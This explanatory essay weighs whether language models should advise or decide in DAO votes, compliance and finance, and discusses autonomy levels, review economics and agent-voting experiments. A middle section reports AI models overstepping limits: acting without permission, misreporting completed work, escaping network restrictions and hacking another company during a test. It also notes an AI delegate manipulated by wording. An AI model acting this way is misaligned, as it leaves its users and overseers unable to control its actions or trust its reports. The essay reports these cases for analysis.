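# Should language models advise or decide? DAO governance, legal compliance and finance

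## What it means for a model to advise or to decide

A language model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, is a system trained on text that produces text in reply to text. When a developer connects a model to tools so that it can act, for example by sending a payment or casting a vote, people usually call the result an agent. Organisations now use both in decisions about money and law. Models summarise proposals for voters, check whether transactions comply with the rules and draft investment recommendations. In some cases their output leads directly to a vote or a trade without anyone approving it first. Some people think models should only advise, others think they may decide, and others would give them authority in steps as they meet stated conditions. Judging between these positions requires knowing what the decisions are and how much of a decision a model can take over before it is no longer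 only advising.

### How a DAO reaches a decision

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a body whose members vote on proposals and which keeps its rules and funds in programs on a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain. The programs, called smart contracts, run exactly as written once their conditions hold. Most DAOs use token-weighted voting, in which each member's vote counts in proportion to the governance tokens they hold or others have delegated to them. Many holders never vote themselves and assign their voting power to a delegate, a person or program that votes for them.

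Procedures differ between DAOs, but usually someone starts by posting an idea, such as a request for a treasury grant, on a public forum. Members question the budget and the author revises it. Many DAOs then hold an informal poll, which costs voters nothing because it runs off the blockchain. If the poll goes well, the author submits a formal proposal to the voting contract, usually after showing that they hold a minimum number of tokens. The formal proposal contains an explanation for voters and the exact instructions the contract will run, such as calling a program or sending a set amount to an address, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that the explanation matches the instructions.

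Voting stays open for a fixed period, typically some days. The proposal passes if it wins a majority and if enough voting power has taken part to reach the quorum, the minimum that the DAO's rules demand. Many DAOs then impose a timelock, a fixed delay between approval and execution during which whoever holds the power to cancel can still stop the decision. After the delay the contract sends the money. No treasurer signs a cheque at the end. (Some DAOs vote off the blockchain and rely on a small group of key holders to carry out the result, which puts people back between the vote and the payment.)

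Very little can be done to reverse a smart contract once it has run. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts a blockchain transaction with an ordinary request to a web service, such as a weather site. If the request fails, the sender gets wrong information and can try again. A signed transaction is final, and an error in it can cause permanent loss. A web service can also revoke a password, whereas anyone who obtains the private key to a blockchain account controls what is in it. Other traders can see a pending transaction before it settles and profit by placing their own around it. For Algithami, the main difficulty is connecting a model that may answer the same question differently on a second run to a blockchain that executes whatever it receives in the same way every time.

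Blockchain transactions have been reversed before, but nobody will do that for an ordinary bad grant. In 2016, after an attacker drained an early fund called The DAO, most of the Ethereum blockchain's community agreed to change the ledger so that investors could recover their money. A minority refused, and the chain split in two.

### Compliance and financial decisions

A compliance decision is a judgement on whether an act, client or document meets the law or a regulator's rules. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges compare new clients' names with sanctions lists and check their identity documents before opening or refusing an account. They also watch transactions and decide which are suspicious enough to report to the authorities. A firm can be penalised for reporting too little, but if it reports everything, investigators receive more reports than they can review. A company that issues or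 lists a token must judge whether the token is a security, because securities law imposes registration and disclosure duties. In the United States that judgement depends largely on the Howey test, which is whether buyers put money into a common enterprise expecting profits from the efforts of others. Checking a list can't answer that question, which is partly why Trozze and colleagues chose cryptocurrency securities cases for their early test of GPT-3.5 as a legal assistant.

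The financial decisions at issue are credit, trading, personal advice on whether a product suits a client, and shareholder votes on directors, pay and resolutions. Shareholder voting closely resembles DAO voting. Both weight votes by holdings, and voters in both often leave the choice to an intermediary.

These cases differ in how long a mistake can be corrected. A lender can reconsider a refused application, although by then the applicant may have lost the house. A shareholder can usually change a vote until the meeting. An executed trade stands, and the firm has to bear the loss or try to offset it with further trades. A DAO payment can be stopped only during its timelock, if it has one. The risk of letting a model act alone therefore depends on whether its mistakes can be corrected in time, as well as on how often it is right.

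### Five roles for the person

Three terms describe the main roles a model can have in a decision. In advisory use, the model recommends and a person decides. In autonomous use, the model's output takes effect without a person's approval. In bounded autonomy, the model decides alone within fixed limits, such as a maximum amount or certain types of decision, and refers the rest to a person.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a finer scale, with five levels named after the role left to the user. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels to sort agents by risk, and traces this way of grading machines back to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles.

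| Level | User's role | Who leads the work | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user; the agent helps on request | Full control; the agent acts only when invoked or after approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan, delegate and carry out tasks | Can edit the agent's work and take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, which asks the user for expertise and preferences | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to edit or take over |
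| 4 | Approver | The agent, which contacts the user only about blockers and consequential actions | Can approve or reject what the agent refers |
| 5 | Observer | The agent alone | Can read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch |

A vendor who advertises a "consultant-level" agent could mean either of two things, because two scales use the word differently. In the scale of Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the person, and the agent is in charge. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces an earlier scale, by Morris and colleagues, in which the same labels describe the AI. There, "AI as a consultant" means a system that plays a substantial part only when a human calls on it, which is close to the bottom of Feng and colleagues' scale.

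Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form and carry out an intention. This capacity depends on the agent's tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it may have a great deal of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. On a blockchain, the most important tool is the signing key. Algithami sorts systems roughly by how much they can do, from software that only reads the ledger, through software that simulates and prepares transactions, to agents that sign for themselves. An agent with no key or delegated signing power cannot vote, even if nobody supervises it.

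### One grant at every level

Suppose a DAO holds forty million dollars and a team of developers asks it for two million to build and maintain a wallet. A delegate with 5 per cent of the voting power has an agent that can read the forum, search the blockchain and sign votes from the delegate's account. The model, the tools and the request ("deal with the wallet grant") stay the same throughout the example. Feng and colleagues also hold these constant in their running example, a research report on generative AI and the American economy, to show that the user's role can change while the technology does not.

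When the delegate is the **operator**, they choose what to look into and in what order. The agent summarises the forum thread and finds out what happened to the team's last grant when the delegate asks. It may suggest comparing the budget with those of similar projects, but it makes the comparison only if the delegate agrees. The delegate then decides how to vote and casts the vote.

As a **collaborator**, the delegate edits a plan the agent drafted, and the two divide the work. The agent traces payments from the earlier grant while the delegate interviews the applicants. When the delegate finds that the agent's cost comparison relies on a project that never existed, they delete the comparison and redo it by hand. The delegate still decides how to vote, and both of these arrangements are plainly advisory.

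As a **consultant**, the delegate answers the agent's questions, such as how much of the treasury may go to one team, or whether a two-year maintenance commitment is worth more than a lower price. The agent turns the answers into a position and a written rationale, and the delegate can pause it or ask for a revision. This level does not specify whether the delegate must agree to the vote before the agent submits it. The model is still advising if that agreement is required, because a person then makes the decision. If the agent signs as soon as the consultation is over, the model has made the decision, using the delegate's preferences.

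As an **approver**, the delegate gives the agent bounded autonomy by setting a rule in advance. The agent votes alone on grants of up to $100,000 and asks about anything larger. The $2 million wallet grant is over the limit, so the delegate receives a finished recommendation to vote in favour and confirms or rejects it. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" at this level by users who have stopped paying attention. A delegate who has confirmed thirty recommendations in a row without opening the proposals still has the right to decide, but relies almost entirely on the agent's judgment. The limit also matters more than the name of the level. With a limit of $3 million, the same agent at the same level would have voted on the wallet grant without asking.

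As an **observer**, the delegate learns of the agent's vote from a log. Switching the agent off prevents its next vote but does not undo this one, since many voting contracts do not let voters change a vote they have cast. If the proposal passes, it can still be cancelled during the timelock, but only by whoever in the DAO has that power, which may well not be the delegate.

Even then, the agent controls 5 per cent of a vote, not two million dollars. The levels describe an agent's relationship to its user, not how much of a collective outcome it determines. If delegates with 60 per cent of the voting power all ask the same model what to do and follow its answer, each is using it as an adviser, but its recommendation decides the grant. A DAO could also give an agent its own grants budget. The members would then be the observers, and the agent would spend the money directly.

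Feng and colleagues conclude from their scale that autonomy is a design decision, separable from ability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined task. They think the operator level suits high-stakes expert work, where the absence of a human would cause accountability problems, and the approver level suits large numbers of smaller decisions. They write that the risks of the observer level may outweigh its benefits in most cases, with possible exceptions for closed test environments and for tasks so complex that human intervention makes the result worse. By that reasoning, a two-million-dollar grant belongs near the bottom of the scale. However, they argue from illustrations and report no experiment that compares the levels on the same decisions.

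### "Until they prove reliability"

Anjum, Arshad and colleagues (2025) make a more direct recommendation for DAOs in *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models*, a June 2025 survey of model tests in fields from engineering to healthcare. In a short passage on decentralised governance, they write that current research cautions that assistants "should remain advisory, not autonomous decision-makers, until they prove reliability". They cite only one work for this, a literature review on blockchain security.

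That review gives them partial support. He, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Blockchain Security*, conclude one section with the judgement that models "must overcome challenges in understanding before they can be fully trusted in autonomous roles", and they add that legal drafting still needs human oversight. The direction is the same. But He and colleagues do not recommend an advisory role, and they set no standard of reliability that would bring one to an end. (The survey's reference list dates the review to 2025 and adds an author, so Anjum and colleagues may have worked from a later revision; the wording quoted is that of the 2024 text.)

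The judgement about autonomous roles has even less evidence behind it. Most of the review concerns code and transactions, with fifteen of the listed works on auditing smart contracts and eight on developing them. The judgement comes at the end of a section on models as participants in cryptocurrency communities, for which He and colleagues list five works, although they mention only "three documents" in their summary. Going by their titles and descriptions, the five cover legal support, community moderation, the use of blockchains to govern AI systems, the sorting of DAO proposals into categories, and the mood of cryptocurrency news and posts, and none involved a model casting a vote or spending treasury funds.

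The review's section on writing smart contracts gives a better reason for caution. Models produced code that was syntactically correct but often had considerable security vulnerabilities. That is a good argument for having someone check the code before it holds money, but it has little bearing on whether a model should vote on a grant. All of this work dates from 2023 and early 2024, when researchers were testing systems such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it cannot settle what current models should be allowed to do.

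The recommendation may be sensible, but it is an opinion, and the citations behind it lead to another opinion. It also depends on the agent being reliable without defining what that means. For the delegate with the wallet grant, a reliable agent might be one that votes as the delegate would have, one whose votes leave the DAO better off, or one that cannot be fooled by a misleading proposal. An agent could meet any one of these standards and fail the other two.

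### How many agents vote

Agents that vote are still rare, at least among projects that sell a token. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since revised with data up to 1 September 2026) classified 855 projects that combine blockchains with AI agents. Of these, 750 had a usable description, and 91 of the descriptions mentioned governance, a DAO, voting or proposals. In 44 of them, the same sentence also mentioned an agent.

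Shen and colleagues then read the 44 and found that only 10, a little over 1 per cent of the 855 projects, describe agents taking part in governance. These include a voting delegate called Governatooorr, from the agent platform Autonolas, and a venture fund led by an agent at ai16z. In another 23, the token gives its human holders a vote and the agent is the product. The remaining 11 describe rules for governing agents.

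Together the 10 projects are worth $1.39 billion, or 9 per cent of the $15.46 billion market value of all the classified projects. Almost all of the 10 projects' value belongs to Internet Computer, a general-purpose blockchain whose description mentions organisations of agents only vaguely. The other nine are worth $50 million, about a third of 1 per cent of the total. Finance is much further along, with 185 projects in the same classification's category of agents for trading and portfolio management.

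Both figures are based on what projects claim about themselves. Shen and colleagues did not count votes cast. For some of the more ambitious uses, such as agents that check whether a DAO has carried out what it voted for, they found no project reporting one in production. The count can also miss real use. The 855 exclude 441 projects without tokens that turned up in a parallel search of the code-sharing site GitHub. No such search would find a delegate who runs a model on a private computer and votes as it recommends, because the blockchain does not record how the delegate decided.

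## The case for advice only

People want to confine models to advice for different reasons. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, object to giving up human control as such. They collected definitions, product claims, industry surveys and news stories about agents. From these they listed fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how giving up more control affects each. They conclude that the more control users give up, the greater the risk to people. They see no clear benefit in full autonomy and think humans should keep some control even over a future system with general intelligence.

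Mitchell and colleagues argue against a narrower class of systems than their title suggests. They sort systems into five levels by how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three, the model chooses between paths, then picks tools and their inputs, then decides whether to carry on with another step. They call an agent fully autonomous only at the highest level, where the model writes and runs new code. An agent that reads a DAO's forum and votes from a delegate's account works with a fixed set of tools, so it sits one level below that. They say such semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit, depending on the task and on how people are involved.

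Someone could therefore accept their thesis and still let an agent vote. Their reasoning does favour advice only, particularly the claim that human judgement remains essential for high-stakes decisions. But they base that reasoning on a reading of the literature and did not measure how often the harms occur at each level.

In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, the political scientist Andrew Hall recommends that AI only advise on votes. He built an agent to advise him on shareholder proposals and got it to reverse a recommendation in about ten minutes. He tells anyone deploying such systems to treat AI as "one advisor among many, not as a solo decision-maker", because models are too open to attack and error to be trusted as automated voters. This is a judgement about present models, and he suggests ways to improve them, so better models could change his mind. Mitchell and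 colleagues, by contrast, want people to keep some control however capable the system is.

### Large losses that nobody can undo

Mitchell and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that make purchases on their own because, for example, an agent that can buy things from someone's bank account can also empty it. By June 2026 the position had shifted a little. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, reports that consumers and merchants still mainly use agents for recommendations and people make the payment, but that companies are working to automate payment too.

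Mitchell and colleagues' other example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations. People then checked the alarm against other warning systems and found it was false. No language model was involved, but the computers' role was advisory, because they gave the warning and people decided how to respond.

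How much a check like this is worth depends on a few quantities. Suppose a model makes a wrong decision with probability p, and each wrong decision costs L. Without review, the expected loss is p·L. Now add a reviewer who catches a share q of the errors. This prevents an expected loss of p·q·L. But the reviewer also costs something, c, in wages and delay, and will sometimes overrule the model when it was right. If that happens to a share r of the correct decisions, at a loss of M each time, the expected damage is (1 − p)·r·M. Review pays when

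p·q·L > (1 − p)·r·M + c

Suppose an error in a DAO payment would cost $1,000,000, the model is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and a review costs $500. Suppose also, for now, that the reviewer never overrules a correct decision, so r is zero. If the reviewer catches half of the errors, the review prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × $1,000,000, or $10,000. If the reviewer catches only 1 per cent of the errors, the review prevents an expected loss of $200, which is less than it costs. With these figures, a reviewer has to catch at least 2.5 per cent of the errors to be worth the cost.

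That standard assumed that r was zero, and a higher r makes it harder to meet. Suppose the reviewer who catches half of the errors also blocks 5 per cent of the good payments, and each blocked payment costs the DAO $200,000 because a useful project falls through. The expected damage from overruling is 0.98 × 0.05 × $200,000, or $9,800. Adding the $500 brings the cost of review to $10,300. This is more than the $10,000 that review saves, so a sceptical reviewer can make things worse even while catching many real mistakes.

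So the size of the loss alone can't determine whether a model should advise or decide. The people who exposed the false alarm in 1980 could check other warning systems, but a delegate who reads only the agent's summary of a grant will probably miss whatever it leaves out.

The best reply to the argument from large losses is that it supports review of large decisions only. If r stays at zero and q at 50 per cent, review saves the DAO more than it costs only when the possible loss exceeds $50,000. An organisation that applied the inequality would give the agent bounded autonomy, with a limit near that figure. The threshold rises as models make fewer errors. At an error rate of 0.2 per cent it is $500,000, provided that reviewers still catch half of the errors when there are so few.

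A defender of advice only can answer that an average is the wrong guide when one error could destroy the organisation. A DAO that loses its whole treasury cannot make the later decisions over which the loss was supposed to average out. This objection is fair, and irreversibility matters most here, because a DAO can survive a loss that it recovers during a timelock. But the objection concerns decisions large enough to ruin an organisation, and a spending limit would also prevent the agent from making those.

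### The same mistake in many places

The inequality treats each decision separately, but if many organisations rely on one model, their errors may coincide. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes how this could happen in lending. If many firms build on the same model components or data, an unnoticed flaw could lead them all to misjudge a certain risk and misprice credit in the same direction. Several important lenders could then suffer losses at once and cut back on lending. The Bank compares this with the 2008 financial crisis, which a collective mispricing of risk helped to cause.

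A hypothetical example shows why the timing of errors matters. Twenty lenders each have a 2 per cent chance of misjudging a certain type of borrower. On average, 0.4 lenders will be wrong, whether or not their errors are related. If the errors are independent, the chance that five or more lenders are wrong together is about 1 in 26,000. If all twenty simply follow the same model, the chance that they are all wrong together is 1 in 50. Each lender's own risk is the same in both cases, so a lender that looked only at its own records would see nothing unusual.

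In markets, similar agents may hold similar positions and sell at the same moment. Breeden warns that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility in stressed markets. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that she told Parliament's Treasury Committee in April that the Bank's tests would focus on this kind of herding. The committee had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach, which the Bank disputed.

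So far this is mostly a concern about the future. In the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee judged that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would threaten the whole system, though it expected the risk to grow, perhaps rapidly. Breeden reports that trading firms mostly give autonomous AI lower-risk work such as research. The Bank, the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, are building a simulation with language models as portfolio managers to find out what such agents would do in a market. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes the simulation and listed the work as ongoing in June.

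The experimental evidence is mixed. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) compared models with human traders in experimental markets. The models' written strategies varied less than the humans' did, as one would expect if agents tend to think alike. But the models also relied more on the asset's fundamental value, and they did not reproduce the large bubbles that human traders create. Similar traders who pay attention to value may be safer than varied traders who chase prices, at least until they all misread the same event. The study dates from February 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models.

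The Bank itself replies that AI could improve firms' risk management, so that fewer are forced to sell when prices fall. It adds that investment managers could use AI to offer each client a more customised portfolio, which would make holdings less alike. The second point comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators.

Correlated advice is also much older than language models. Hall notes that two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, control over 90 per cent of the market for advice on shareholder votes, and he cites research suggesting that an ISS recommendation may move a vote by 20 percentage points. He imagines three AI systems controlling 80 per cent of such votes, with companies and activists studying the systems to learn which phrasing produces the votes they want. Control would be hardly more concentrated than in today's market for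 advice, but Hall thinks the new arrangement could be worse because models seem vulnerable to adversarial wording that may not work on people.

ISS and Glass Lewis are a difficulty for the advice-only position, because they only advise. Keeping a person in charge of each decision doesn't make the decisions independent if everyone follows the same adviser. It helps only to the extent that people catch the adviser's mistakes. Suppose again that delegates with 60 per cent of a DAO's voting power all consult one model, and that it wrongly recommends approving a grant. If delegates holding half of that voting power spot the error and vote against, the group's support drops to 30 per cent, and the grant needs other backers to pass. If delegates holding only 1 per cent of it spot the error, support is still 59.4 per cent. Moderately good reviewers can therefore help more with a vote than with a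 single payment, because they don't all have to notice the error, but poor reviewers make almost no difference. The Bank's 2024 survey is not encouraging, since about half of the firms said that they only partly understood the AI technologies they used.

### Agents that go beyond their authority

A model can also do damage by completing a task well when nobody authorised it to go that far. In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly for this reason. The Wall Street Journal broke the news, and CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) and Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* relay its report. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission,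 sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. It also did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done.

The same model was better at finishing difficult work. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up when a task becomes hard. A delegate might ask their agent to analyse the wallet grant and then get on a plane. The agent finishes the analysis, finds that voting closes in an hour and gets no answer to its messages. Stopping there would not help the delegate that day, but voting would mean making a decision that nobody authorised it to make.

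*OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes the release as delayed, whereas the Journal wrote that OpenAI was scrapping it. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the company will investigate what caused the regression and keep refining the underlying model.

The case is good evidence that a more capable model is not necessarily more obedient. It is weaker evidence about how often agents overstep, since the findings come from OpenAI's own tests and Jain's statement gives no rates. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an outside body, the UK's AI Security Institute, found in simulations that the already released GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks through a target's software suppliers. In a real break-in during the summer,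 hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents hacked into Hugging Face after being given a cybersecurity test to complete. None of these cases involved a vote or a treasury payment.

One reply is to enforce the limits outside the model. An agent without the signing key can't cast votes, and it can't exceed a $100,000 payment cap set by a smart contract. On this view, once there is a limit the agent cannot alter, the user has no reason to approve every action within it.

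This reply also shows a weakness in advice only. "Recommend, but do not act" is a limit on what a model may do, and an agent that ignores its other limits may ignore that one too. The delegate on the plane had asked only for analysis. Advice only protects against overstepping when a person holds the key, but much less when the agent holds it and has simply been told to wait. Even when a person holds the key, an agent that misreports its own work is a bad adviser, because the person approving the decision relies on that report.

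External limits can fail as well. On 20 September, according to the same Mint report, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to work offline got through a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. That would be fast enough to cancel a DAO payment with a two-day timelock, but a payment without one would already have gone through.

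Financial regulators share the concern about unauthorised action but haven't concluded that models should only advise. In June the Financial Stability Board (2026) opened a consultation on twelve practices for financial firms that adopt AI. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports that the FSB urges firms to set clear boundaries for agents, warning that they may stray from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to step in quickly. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* adds that the limits of human review at scale shaped the FSB's advice on oversight. Breeden says that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic", and raises the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches to halt trading when faulty models cause a collapse.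 If she is right, requiring people to approve every action would mean either far fewer agent actions or many approvals given without thought.

### A vote as a human judgement

The objections so far would weaken if models became accurate, varied and obedient, but another would remain. A vote is supposed to express what people think after considering the question. When an agent votes for a delegate, the delegate doesn't consider the question or make a judgement, even if the agent always chooses what the delegate would have chosen.

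One argument for advice only is that people often don't have a settled preference until they deliberate. A delegate who tells an agent in January that no team should receive more than 5 per cent of the treasury may think differently in June, after reading why the wallet needs two years of maintenance. The agent can apply the January answer perfectly and still miss the change. Deliberation also benefits everyone else. DAO proposers take forum questions seriously partly because the people asking will vote, and members who leave the vote to agents have less reason to read the budget.

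Hall makes a cautious version of this case. He writes that deliberation already fails in many places, and that AI assistants may degrade it further and leave voters less informed and less engaged. He does not measure this effect, and he thinks assistants could have the opposite effect if people use them to learn about the issues.

The reply to this argument comes from Hall's own description of how people vote now. California's ballot in November 2024 had ten statewide propositions, followed by a long list of judges, school boards and water districts, and the official guide ran to 128 pages. Most voters he knows research the top of the ballot, skim a few propositions, and guess or leave blanks further down. A model would read the last item as carefully as the first. The same comparison applies in a DAO, where many token holders never vote. Little deliberation is lost when a model votes for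 someone who would have guessed, and a vote based on that person's stated values may express their views better than the guess.

This reply works well for neglected ballots, but less well for a professional delegate, whom other members chose for their judgement. The deliberation argument applies to votes, and to legal and financial decisions that depend on values, such as how much risk a family should take with its savings. It has little bearing on checking names against a sanctions list, where a bank wants the right answer, not the clerk's opinion.

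Even for votes, this argument doesn't fully support limiting models to advice. Hall imagines a California election in 2028 in which 40 per cent of voters get some help from AI. A campaign tests the wording of a housing measure against the major models until their summaries are favourable, and the measure passes. Hall asks whether the voters or their AI intermediaries chose it, yet most of those voters had only asked for a summary or a suggestion before casting their own votes. Hall estimates, from work with two colleagues, that one in five Americans already asks ChatGPT for political advice.

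Whether advice preserves deliberation therefore depends on what it gives people to think about. A bare "vote yes" can replace a voter's judgement almost as completely as an automated vote. Hall proposes giving users a choice of models with different political leanings, and tools that warn them when a small change in a proposal's wording would reverse the recommendation. A delegate who saw such a warning on the wallet grant would have a reason to read the proposal.

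## The case for letting models decide

Most token holders don't look at proposals, so they would never see a warning about the wallet grant's wording. People who would let models decide therefore compare a model's vote with a decision made by the few large holders and delegates who vote when other members stay away. They also argue that a model can read every proposal and apply a stated rule the same way each time, and that some financial decisions cannot wait for a person.

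### Who decides when members stay away

*A Review of DAO Governance* (Han, Lee and Li, 2025) cites research which found that 24 per cent of token holders take part in a typical vote off the blockchain and about 11 per cent in votes on it, where voters pay a transaction fee. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) gives an average of only 6.3 per cent, taken from earlier studies. Turnout is usually higher when measured by voting power instead of by number of holders, because the largest holders are also the most active voters. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) explains that large holders vote more because voting takes them little more effort than it takes small holders, but their votes have far more effect.

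Counts of holders may also understate turnout somewhat, because someone who owns five wallets and votes from one of them is counted as one voter and four abstainers. Small shareholders in companies often don't vote either. Han and colleagues put turnout in company votes at around 80 per cent for institutions but 30 per cent for retail investors.

Concentration of voting power is the more striking problem. Across 179 major DAOs, the three largest addresses hold 67 per cent of the voting power on average. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all holders' shares, averages 0.29, about what it would be if three or four holders owned everything in equal shares. *Slaying the Dragon* reports a study of 872 DAOs in which project insiders had enough votes, on average, to win alone in 7.54 per cent of them. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022) found that 15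 per cent of the tokens in circulation were enough to take control of Uniswap, a large cryptocurrency exchange, because only delegated tokens can vote there and few holders had delegated theirs.

Delegation raises participation in DAO votes, but *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) finds that delegated voting power is usually more concentrated than direct voting power. The one exception is 0x Protocol, which lets a wallet divide its votes among several delegates. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) finds that delegation often leaves members with delegates whose interests differ from theirs.

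A personal agent looks attractive by comparison because it would vote on one member's behalf, following that member's stated views, and nobody would have to hand their tokens to a well-known delegate. However, it can't do much about concentrated ownership. If the three largest holders have 67 per cent of the votes and agree, they win even if agents cast every other vote against them. Agents for absent members can change the result only where the large holders disagree or own less than half of the votes cast.

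### Event Horizon's agents

The DAO that governs Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, tried to get round this limit by lending votes to small holders. In September 2024 it delegated 7 million of its own ARB tokens to a pool managed by the project Event Horizon. The aim, according to Arbitrum DAO's *Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool*, was to enfranchise "the tens of thousands of small voters", who would together direct far more voting power than they owned.

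At first, Event Horizon's members voted for themselves. The organization had estimated that it could attract more than 2,600 voters, but it reported an average of about 15 per proposal in October and 18 in December (Event Horizon, 2024). A few months later, it offered each member an agent. Members answered questions for a couple of minutes, and the agent then read proposals and forum debates and voted without asking them again. Members could see the planned vote in advance and tell the agent to change it. Event Horizon reported that about 150 agents were voting within two weeks.

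This was autonomous use with a right to object, and the votes counted. L2BEAT, itself a delegate in the DAO, noted in May 2025 that the pool was the DAO's 19th largest delegate. By Event Horizon's own calculation, each voter directed about 43,000 ARB, then worth over $20,000.

Event Horizon defended the change with arithmetic. It argued that 1,000 agents which each match their owner's wishes 95 per cent of the time are better than ten people voting for themselves. Suppose a share s of the members favours a grant, and each agent votes as its owner would with probability a. If agents are equally likely to err in either direction, the expected share of agents voting in favour is

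s·a + (1 − s)·(1 − a)

If 60 per cent of members favour the grant and each agent has a 95 per cent chance of voting as its member would, on average 59 per cent of agents will vote in favour. With 1,000 agents, the majority is almost certain to match that of the members. Ten members drawn at random would vote against the grant about 17 per cent of the time and tie another 20 per cent, so Event Horizon is correct on these assumptions.

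But the assumption about errors matters a great deal. Suppose 54 per cent of members oppose the grant, and the 5 per cent of agents that err all vote yes for owners who wanted no. Support rises from 46 to 51 per cent and the grant passes, even though the agents are 95 per cent accurate.

The 95 per cent figure was also an illustration. Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) tested an AI voter on past DAO proposals, but Event Horizon planned to judge its agents by asking owners after votes and tracking whether they kept using the service. By the second measure, an owner who had forgotten about the agent would count as satisfied.

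The main objection is that turnout rose but participation did not. One delegate replied that the DAO had approved a plan to give people a meaningful say, and that a disinterested voter who instructs an agent does not have one. A user reported that every attempt to override an agent's vote had failed. In the forum thread *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, the delegate SEEDGov asked who controlled the 187 active agents when barely 18 people had voted in December.

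Event Horizon had already caught someone using fake accounts to sway the pool. To prevent this from happening again, it began tracking internet addresses, reading members' conversations with their agents and reserving the right to freeze suspicious groups of agents. It admitted that this was more centralised but thought it was worthwhile. Members now depended on the operator, which could block their votes, instead of on large delegates.

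It also offered to make the pool abstain from contentious votes that the pool was likely to decide. That would have made the experiment much safer, but it would also have removed most of the reason for running it, since small holders would have had a say only when it didn't affect the outcome.

L2BEAT asked the DAO to choose between keeping the delegation unchanged, cutting it to 100,000 ARB and ending it. The cut won in June 2025, and according to an update in the forum thread, 6.9 million ARB were being returned to the treasury. Event Horizon supported the proposal to revisit its delegation, and its own pool backed the cut by 189 votes to 25. Split among 187 agents, 100,000 ARB is about 535 each, worth less than $300.

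Delegates mostly objected to the change of plan and to low human turnout. They did not cite mistaken votes by the agents as a reason for the cut. Several wanted the experiment to continue on a smaller scale. One delegate who had initially disliked the agents preferred to keep all 7 million votes in the pool because the DAO was struggling to reach its quorum. His point was practical, but a quorum is meant to ensure that enough members care about a decision, and automatic votes can meet it even when almost no members care.

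### Reading every proposal

A more modest way to address the shortage of attention is to have the model read everything and tell people what it found. Event Horizon's records allow a rough comparison. It added AI summaries to every proposal by the end of October 2024, and turnout in the following months stayed below 20. When agents began to vote, turnout passed 100 within weeks. This suggests that reading isn't the only burden, though it is weak evidence about people's willingness to vote, since the pool was small and each agent keeps voting by default. Event Horizon also blamed long forum arguments, video calls, and having to sign the same decision twice. The delegate who had criticised Event Horizon thought that most people simply aren't interested in governance, even when someone offers them a share of 7 million votes.

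Cybergov, a voting system on the Polkadot blockchain, uses agents that do not act for individual members. Its developer, Karim Jedda, describes in *Cybergov V0* how three language models evaluate each funding proposal from different points of view. The system combines their answers, submits a vote and publishes its reasons without his intervention. The Web3 Foundation, which runs a delegation programme on Polkadot, gave it voting power, but Jedda does not say how much.

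Jedda's case for using three models is that they act like a small jury. If each model is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three models are each right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right 64.8 per cent of the time. But voting lowers accuracy if each model is right less than half the time; at 40 per cent each, the vote is right only 35.2 per cent of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is as accurate as a single model. The three Cybergov models all read the same text, cleaned up by another model, so their errors are probably not independent.

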